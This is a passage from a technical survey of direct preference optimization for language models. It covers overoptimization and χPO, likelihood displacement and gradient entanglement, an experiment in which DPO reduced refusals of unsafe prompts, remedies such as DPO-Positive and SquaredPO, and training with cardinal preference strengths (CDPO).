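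In their experiment with real text, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters on the same summarization task, with three runs per setting and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were:

| Beta | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
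| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting, a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or beta is too small, where it greatly reduces the harm. Even so, its win rate fell by eight points between the second and fourth epochs at the larger beta.

χPO also comes with a guarantee. Let $J$ be a model's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, $\pi^*$ any model one might compare it with, and $n$ the number of pairs. If beta suits the comparison model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

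$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$R$ is the largest possible true reward, $V$ limits the differences in implicit reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. The important quantity is $C^{\pi^*}$, which measures how well the data cover the comparison model. If that model always writes the same response, $C^{\pi^*}$ is 2 when the reference model writes that response half the time, and a million when it does so once in a million attempts. So χPO should do nearly as well as any model whose responses are common in the data. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any model in the class, so they are useless when some models in the class write responses that the data never contain.

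The guarantee has several conditions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind without that assumption. The class of models must include the ideal one. The limit $V$ must hold for every pair of responses, but the χPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it cannot enforce the limit on others. The best beta also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and the factor $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 if rewards span five units.

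The responses must also come from the reference model, and in practice they often don't. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Developers who train a smaller model on it can't compute how likely GPT-4 was to write each response. Their alternative trains several copies of a model on separate parts of the data. It then favours responses to which every copy gives a reasonable probability, because the copies should disagree about responses the data don't cover. This improved on DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the proof covers only finitely many prompts and responses.

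### Confidence in answers

DPO may also make models overconfident. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies with supervised fine-tuning, with GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) and with DPO, using the same 35,000 examples from seven sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer, relative to the other options. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

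Confidence was scored with AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
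| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO slightly lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it also reduced the calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to higher accuracy, with the model still badly overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 58%. Almost all of the fall in AUROC came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six sets barely changed. The preference pairs were also unusual, since the rejected response to an open-ended question was an empty string. The clearest result is that supervised fine-tuning did much better than DPO on both measures.

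This kind of calibration differs from matching preference strength. Confidence in an answer should match the chance that the answer is correct, whereas a margin that tracks the agreement rate should match the share of people who prefer one response to another. Almost everyone who knows the right answer to a quiz question will prefer it to a wrong one, so a margin that matched agreement would be very large on most of these pairs. Matching margins to preference strength would therefore not fix this overconfidence and could make it worse.

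### Limiting the gap without strength labels

Developers can keep margins from growing too large in several ways that use no strength labels, so that risk doesn't by itself show that margins should match the strength of preference.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, since response quality often peaks well before the end of an epoch. Choosing when to stop requires a good measure of quality, such as judgments of newly generated responses. Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide.

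A larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference, although it doesn't make the margin smaller. Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively ends once the push on the log-ratio gap $h$ falls below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. The gap then ends at

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\right).$$

In tests with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, the measured gaps followed roughly this shape, with $\varepsilon$ near 0.0006. At that value, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the predicted log-ratio gap from 51 to 21, while the margin, which is beta times the gap, rises from 5.1 to 6.2. The final KL divergence per token was higher at a beta of 0.002 (0.83) than at 0.01 (0.54), but at betas below 0.001 the model hardly moved, because beta also scales the size of each training step.

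Capping the margin can also help, depending on the form of the cap. SLiC stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches 1, but it still overoptimized about as much as DPO. At a beta of 0.01, a margin of 1 allows a log-ratio gap of 100. IPO, which also penalizes margins above its target, did better without any labels for preference strength.

Developers can also get finite targets from ordinary labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) studied why iterative DPO, which repeats training in rounds, tends to beat a single round on a fixed dataset. Controlled experiments suggested that the advantage comes from the separate preference model it uses. Zhang's method first trains a preference model, then transfers what that model has learned to the language model. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about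 42% less training time.

Matching preference strength also wouldn't be enough to prevent overoptimization, because much of the damage comes from responses that people haven't compared, and strength labels don't cover those. In the example with three responses, annotators split evenly between A and B, and a margin of zero matches that split exactly. But the model can have that margin and still write C almost every time.

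Strength labels could still improve on a uniform cap. When people are closely split on a pair, a single label often favours the less popular response, and a uniform cap lets the model move as far on that label as on one that everybody would endorse. A lower cap for weak preferences would limit the damage. An experiment to test this would have to separate the information in the strength labels from the effect of smaller margins overall. It could shuffle the strength labels among the pairs, which keeps the same mix of caps but removes their link to preference, and then compare models trained with the real and shuffled labels at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

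## Why can the gap widen while the preferred response becomes less likely?

Suppose a reference model gives the chosen response to some prompt a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. The table shows two models that DPO could produce from it with a beta of 0.1.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
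| Reference model | −20 | −22 | | | |
| Model A | −18 | −30 | +2 | −8 | 1.0 |
| Model B | −30 | −42 | −10 | −20 | 1.0 |

Both models have the same DPO loss on this pair and the same predicted preference, 73%. But model A is about 7 times more likely than the reference model to write the chosen response, and model B is about 22,000 times less likely. In model B, the probability lost by these two responses has moved to other responses, which may be better or worse.

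In practice, DPO often moves models toward model B. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss on a dataset and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They apply the same test to single pairs.

### Gradient entanglement

A single training step is enough to show the mechanism. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change to the model's parameters raises each one fastest. A DPO step adds $C(g_w - g_l)$ to the parameters, where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the weight $\sigma(-m)$. If the step is small, the log-probability of a response changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the step. From this Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common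 Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive

$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step cannot shrink the margin. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \|g_w\|^2.$$

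Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement" because the change in each response's probability depends on the other's gradient. If the inner product exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$ instead, both responses become more likely.

Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The chosen response becomes less likely exactly when $\rho > \|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$, so the gradients must point in similar directions and the rejected one must be longer. Yuan and colleagues often found that it was longer. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 2, and the cosine is 0.8. The inner product is 1.6, so the chosen log-probability changes by $-0.6C$ and the rejected one by $-2.4C$. The gap widens by $1.8C$, so the chosen log-probability falls by one unit for every three units the gap widens.

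Responses that share much of their text tend to have similar gradients. Yuan and colleagues analyze a pair that differs in one word, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The words before the difference have the same context in both responses, so the upward and downward updates to their probabilities cancel. At the differing word, "positive" becomes more likely relative to "negative", as intended.

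The chosen response can become less likely because of the words after the one that differs. These words are the same in both responses, and training pushes their probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Their contexts are almost the same, so each push also affects the other response. The pushes don't cancel exactly, because a word has a larger gradient when its probability is lower. If the model gives the shared ending less probability after "negative" (rejected) than after "positive" (chosen), the downward push is stronger, and the ending becomes less likely in the chosen response too. A longer ending then lowers the chosen response's probability more.

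Experiments with the small language model GPT-2 followed this pattern. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses shared a short ending, it became less likely, and a longer shared ending lowered its probability further. But the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall in either case with a shared ending. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the formula is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting individual runs.

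Training on other pairs in the data also contributes to the drop. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair, and the chosen response became more likely, as did another response with a similar meaning. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to updates for one response changing the probability of others with similar meanings.

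### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Displacement does not require long responses or large datasets. Razin and colleagues used prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, each answered with a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt, and did this ten times for each pair of answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

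| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
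| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Replacing "Yes" with "yes", as Llama did, is benign. But training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes", the opposite of both labelled answers. They found similar results in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, and also with IPO. Since IPO sets a finite target for the gap, limiting the gap does not by itself prevent displacement.

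"Yes" can become more likely because of how a language model picks a token. The model computes a vector called a hidden embedding and takes its inner product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A larger inner product makes the token more likely. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's. When the two tokens have similar meanings, much of their vectors cancels out, and the remaining difference can point toward the vector for "Yes".

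In an invented two-dimensional example, "No" has the vector (−2, 1), "Never" has (−3, 0) and "Yes" has (2, 1), where the first coordinate represents agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding raises the score of "Yes" by 3 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, but "Yes" gains on both.

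Training also changes the token vectors, and this change favours the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, the chosen token in a single-token pair could not become less likely. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result under a similar assumption. Real training changes the hidden embeddings, and the experiments show how much this can affect the chosen token's probability.

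### A score for finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a score that Razin and colleagues call centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, an inner product minus the squared length of the chosen side. Computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

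To test the score, the team took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest score, and trained a separate model on each group. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and this ordering held in every model they tried. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses became more likely. Earlier work had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a warning sign, but it did not predict displacement.

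The score also depends on response length. The inner product of two hidden embeddings is nearly always positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to filter data in their main experiment, on safety.

### When refusals turn into compliance

For that experiment, they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the preferred one. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

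On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Helpfulness can't explain this, because the training data rewarded only refusal.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was separating one refusal from another, much as it had separated "No" from "Never", and the probability they lost went to compliant answers. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the harm did not depend on which one the reward model had picked. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

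Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. However, the filter has to discard most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusal rates dropped again. Razin and colleagues leave open whether the filter would help with general instruction-following.

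The harm from displacement depends on what else the model might write. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general-purpose assistants, because DPO has improved many of them and an open-ended request has many good answers. When a mathematics problem has few correct solutions, almost any probability that a correct solution loses goes to wrong ones. A drop in the chosen response's probability may even be desirable if that response is mediocre and the model moves to something better. The log-probability of the chosen responses can reveal displacement, but finding out whether it did any harm requires examining the model's new responses.

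### Breaking the symmetry between the two responses

Apart from filtering, most remedies change how hard the loss pushes on each response. Let $d_w$ be the weight of the upward push on the chosen response and $d_l$ the weight of the downward push on the rejected one. DPO always makes them equal. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that, when the gradients have a positive cosine $\rho$, a small step preserves or raises the chosen log-probability without raising the rejected one exactly when

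$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses become less likely, while a ratio above 2.5 would make both more likely. As the responses become more alike and $\rho$ approaches 1, the band shrinks to a point.

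The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss. This raises $d_w$ by $\lambda$ and leaves $d_l$ unchanged. With beta at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 2 at the start of training, inside the band in the example. By the time the margin reaches 2.197, the preference push has shrunk to a fifth of its initial size while the likelihood push has stayed the same, so the ratio is 6 and both responses become more likely. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of overshoot with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a method that includes such a term. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen responses became more likely under CPO and other losses with a likelihood term, while both responses became less likely under DPO.

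**DPO-Positive.** This method, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\Big).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, model A from the start of this section keeps its margin of 1.0. Model B has lost ten units of log-probability on the chosen response, so the penalty is 1.0 and its effective margin in the loss is zero. The penalty works like an offset, but it depends on how training has changed the chosen response's log-probability, not on how strongly people prefer that response. The chosen log-probability rose steadily under DPO-Positive in the Reddit tests.

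*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - f\,\hat r_l)$, and the ratio $d_w/d_l$ becomes $1/f$. With $f$ at 0.9, model A scores 0.92 and model B scores 0.80, so model A now has the lower loss. The paper proves that a step with a smaller $f$ leaves the chosen log-probability higher than a DPO step would if the chosen and rejected gradients have a positive inner product on average. In Llama 3 8B before preference training, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. A smaller $f$ usually also reduces the margin and makes ranking less accurate.

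After training with $f$ at 0.95, the model's perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a lower value means that it predicts the text better. This confirms that the chosen responses kept more probability, but it doesn't show that the model writes better ones. Results were mixed on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of 10. The best of 16 settings scored 6.74 with Llama 3 8B, against 6.51 for DPO, and 7.04 with Qwen 2 7B, against 6.88. But only seven settings beat DPO with Llama and only three with Qwen, and the best setting differed between the models. Raising $f$ above 1, to 1.05, soon made Llama's output unreadable.

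**Reward calibration.** Chen and colleagues adjust the ratio during training. They estimate the lengths of the two gradients and rescale the pushes so that $d_w/d_l$ equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024. In the numerical example, this ratio raises the chosen log-probability by $0.28C$ and lowers the rejected one by $0.57C$, so the gap widens by $0.85C$, less than half as much as under DPO.

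They also tested losses that score the two responses separately, with no shared margin. One of these, DIL-BCE, has weights that correspond to the loss $-\log\sigma(h_w) - \log\sigma(-h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. This loss is 0.13 for model A and 10 for model B. The table gives the average score of a Mistral 7B model on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning after training with DIL-BCE or one of three other methods. DDRO also scores the responses separately, and SimPO is a variant of DPO with length normalization and no reference model.

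| Method | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| DDRO | 16.5 | 36.3 |
| SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.4 | 36.3 |

The large gains from calibration come from runs that failed without it. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, no better than guessing. Calibration made almost no difference to runs that had gone well. With Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, it raised DPO's average only from 44.8 to 45.3. DDRO's failure also shows that separating the two responses in the loss isn't enough to keep training stable.

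### Changing the divergence

Another approach changes the penalty that keeps the model near the reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a more general penalty, $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f(z)$, where $z$ is the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. KL is the case $f(z) = z\log z$. The algebra used to derive DPO then gives an implicit reward of $\beta f'(z)$.

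They point out that the resulting loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best model gives every response in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the value of $z$ that minimizes $f$. This value is about 0.37 for KL and about 0.57 for the chi-squared method in the previous section. To avoid building in a fall in probability, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above.

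Pipano and colleagues choose $f(z) = (\log z)^2/2$, which meets this condition and gives an implicit reward of $\beta\log z/z$. They call the method SquaredPO. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, and this function isn't, but they prove that the derivation works without convexity. Dividing by $z$ makes the reward very sensitive to a fall in probability. At a beta of 0.1, if the chosen response's probability stays the same, the margin reaches 1 when the rejected response's probability falls to about 17% of its reference value. Under DPO, it would have to fall to 1/22,000 of that value.

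The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on the Reddit summaries. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability during DPO's first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The table gives win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4.

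| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage that DPO's overoptimization causes during long training, but its model was hardly better than the original at any point. Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, and it may not be sufficient, given the remaining falls in the preferred response's likelihood.

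### What a correct margin leaves open

Suppose that 73% of people prefer the chosen response in the example at the start of this section. A margin of 1.0 then matches the agreement rate in both models, including the one that has almost stopped generating the preferred response. The margin also matches in both models if it represents intensity and this preference is assigned one unit of reward. The margin determines only the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities.

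Kim and colleagues prove that the earlier example with responses A, B and C generalizes to whole datasets. A model that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if its probabilities for all the judged responses to a prompt shrink by the same factor.

Subtracting an offset $\Delta$ from the margin still allows the gap to widen while the preferred response becomes less likely. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$, and both responses get the same new weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta - m)$. R-DPO uses such an offset, based on the difference in length between the responses. In the Reddit tests by Yuan and colleagues, both log-probabilities tended to fall under R-DPO, as they did under DPO. An offset based on preference strength would enter the loss in the same place. It would change how strongly and how long training acts on a pair, but not whether a small step on that pair raises or lowers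 the probability of the chosen response.

A larger offset can therefore make displacement worse. In the earlier example, the chosen response lost one unit of log-probability for every three units the gap widened. If that proportion held throughout training, raising the target margin by 1 at a beta of 0.1 would widen the gap by ten units and make the chosen response about 28 times less likely.

Strength labels would limit the damage when similar responses are also about equally good, such as two refusals in slightly different words, because a weak preference calls for a small margin. But two sets of instructions for a medicine may differ only in whether the dose is 5 mg or 50 mg. The preference between them is very strong, so matching it requires a large margin, and widening the gap between such similar texts can make the chosen response less likely. A developer who wants that margin also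 needs a way to keep the correct instructions from becoming less likely, such as the penalty in DPO-Positive, which reduces the margin only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model.

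## Is there a reason for margins to carry intensity and not only order?

People prefer the right dose of a medicine to one ten times too high much more strongly than they prefer a tidier sentence to a less tidy one, but ordinary preference data record each preference as a single win. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training needs information about the strength of preferences too. A developer ends up with one model for all prompts, and that model may be better than its rivals on some prompts and worse on others.

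In their example, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 units per prompt. The developer should want model A, even though model B wins two of the three prompts.

### A theorem about ordinal data

Whitfill and Slocum generalize the example in a theorem about algorithms that learn from ordinal feedback. Such an algorithm receives any number of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. It then picks a model from a feasible set, the models that training could produce. No such algorithm picks the most preferred model for every feasible set and every preference a developer could have.

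The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better response to prompt 1 and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model, while another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would label every pair the same way. An algorithm that sees only the labels gets the same data from both developers and returns the same model to both, so one of them gets the model they like less. Extra pairs don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

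Order would be enough if one feasible model gave the best response to every prompt. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the pairs. Some of these pairs may have had labels that most people would disagree with, and a better model should have a higher loss on those, so the figure probably overstates the trade-offs.

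The KL penalty creates trade-offs even for a model that could represent any probabilities, because it penalizes every move away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the two responses to each prompt equally often. The better response is worth 4 units more than the worse one on a medical prompt, and 0.4 units more on a spelling prompt. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then has margins of 4 and 0.4. The table sets beta to 1 and compares this solution with a model that has equal margins on both prompts and the same total KL divergence, 0.62.

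| | Margins match rewards | Equal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, medical prompt | 4 | 1.92 |
| Margin, spelling prompt | 0.4 | 1.92 |
| Chance of the better response, medical | 98% | 87% |
| Chance of the better response, spelling | 60% | 87% |
| Total reward gained over the reference | 1.97 | 1.64 |

The matched margins gain 20% more reward for the same total movement, which is a reason for the margin itself to carry intensity. The theorem alone shows only that developers need to know about intensity, and they could also use that knowledge to choose prompts or weight pairs.

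Whitfill and Slocum also show that if a developer's preferences between models satisfy four standard conditions from decision theory, the value of a model is the sum, over prompts, of the expected reward of its responses. The rewards are unique except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each prompt. The constants cancel when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the ratio of two such differences is meaningful even when they belong to different prompts. One of the conditions, continuity, rules out absolute prohibitions because it implies that improvements elsewhere can always make up for a small enough chance of a terrible answer, which some developers might deny.

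### When choices reveal intensity anyway

Noisy choices can carry some of the missing information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that if one person compared the same responses many times and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the frequencies of their choices would reveal their rewards up to a constant. But frequencies can miss how much a difference matters. In the earlier example from Whitfill and Slocum, people would reject a spelling error about as often as dangerous medical advice.

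Shared structure among responses can also help. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) considers rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. If the responses vary enough in those features, their order determines the weights up to a common scale. For example, if people prefer a clumsy but accurate answer to an elegant one with a small mistake, accuracy must count for more than elegance, even though nobody said how strong the preference was. The unknown scale does no harm because changing beta can compensate for it. For rewards without this structure, the paper guarantees that order is enough only when there is no KL penalty.

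A language model that learns general features may therefore recover some intensity from ordinal labels. But annotators compare responses to the same prompt. They can weigh a spelling error against a wrong dose when both occur in answers to the same medical question, but not when they occur in different conversations. To infer how the errors compare across conversations, a developer has to assume that spelling matters equally in both.

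### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected preference intensities directly from annotators. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's dialogue data. Annotators picked the better response and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it over the worse one. For some pairs, they instead rated the improvement relative to a reference improvement assigned a value of 1. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, and ratings on a five-point scale don't have this property.

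Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled the data and reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than picking a winner. Each training pair has an amount from one annotator. On a small separate set, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

One annotator gave an amount of 6.34 to a pair in which one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair of answers about the term "nuclear family" got 0.13, since both were accurate and the better one was only more formal and informative.

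The training method, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), fits the margin $m$ to the stated amount $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = (m - w)^2.$$

For a pair with one label, the best margin is $w$ under this loss and infinite under DPO. If several people judge a pair, the best margin is the average of their amounts, counted as negative for anyone who prefers the other response. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the gradient on each pair's margin is proportional to $w$, so a pair worth $5 gets a gradient 25 times as large as a pair worth 20 cents, whereas DPO gives both the same gradient.

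Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given amounts for every possible pair, RLHF finds the most preferred feasible model if its reward model minimizes this squared error. CDPO has the same solution only under the assumptions of the original DPO derivation, including that the model can represent the ideal solution. That assumption leaves a gap in the argument, because limits on what a model can represent are one cause of trade-offs between prompts.

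### Three experiments

One experiment was small enough for annotators to compare whole models. Two models differed on only three prompts, and training adjusted only the weight of each model in a mixture of the two. Annotators gave labels and amounts for the three prompts and also chose between the models. CDPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the difference may be somewhat inflated.

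For a realistic training run, they trained Mistral 7B on pairs from UltraFeedback, using a reward model's scores as the true rewards. CDPO received the exact difference in score, while DPO received only which response scored higher. CDPO improved reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. When ranking held-out pairs, the two methods were about equal where the difference in reward was small, and CDPO was better where it was large. These results show that intensity helps when the labels are exact. They don't settle how far developers can trust human ratings of preference strength, which are inexact.

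The remaining experiment used the same training recipe with the human amounts. In the table, a method ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response a higher implicit reward.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
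| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on substance and worse on style, as expected if it prioritizes the more important differences. But both methods ranked pairs barely better than chance, and the table has no error bars. The results also depend heavily on beta, which was 0.1 here. At 0.25, both methods ranked only 34.0% of pairs correctly, well below chance. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% correctly and DPO 50.0%, and a shift of effort from minor pairs to important ones would not explain a 15-point gain on all pairs. CDPO still had higher accuracy weighted by stated amount at all three settings. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the methods differed by less than half a point.

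Whitfill and Slocum also compared margins with stated amounts on held-out pairs, and CDPO's squared error was 55.92% lower than DPO's. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts were only noise. But the comparison favours CDPO, which is trained to minimise this error, and even pure noise could produce a large difference. Suppose the amounts have a variance of 1 and nothing predicts them. A model that always gives the average amount has a squared error of 1. Margins with the same average and variance, but unrelated to the amounts, have an error of 2, so the first model's error is 50% lower even though there is no signal to learn. The correlation between margins and amounts would be a fairer measure, because it ignores differences in scale.

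### What a stated payment measures

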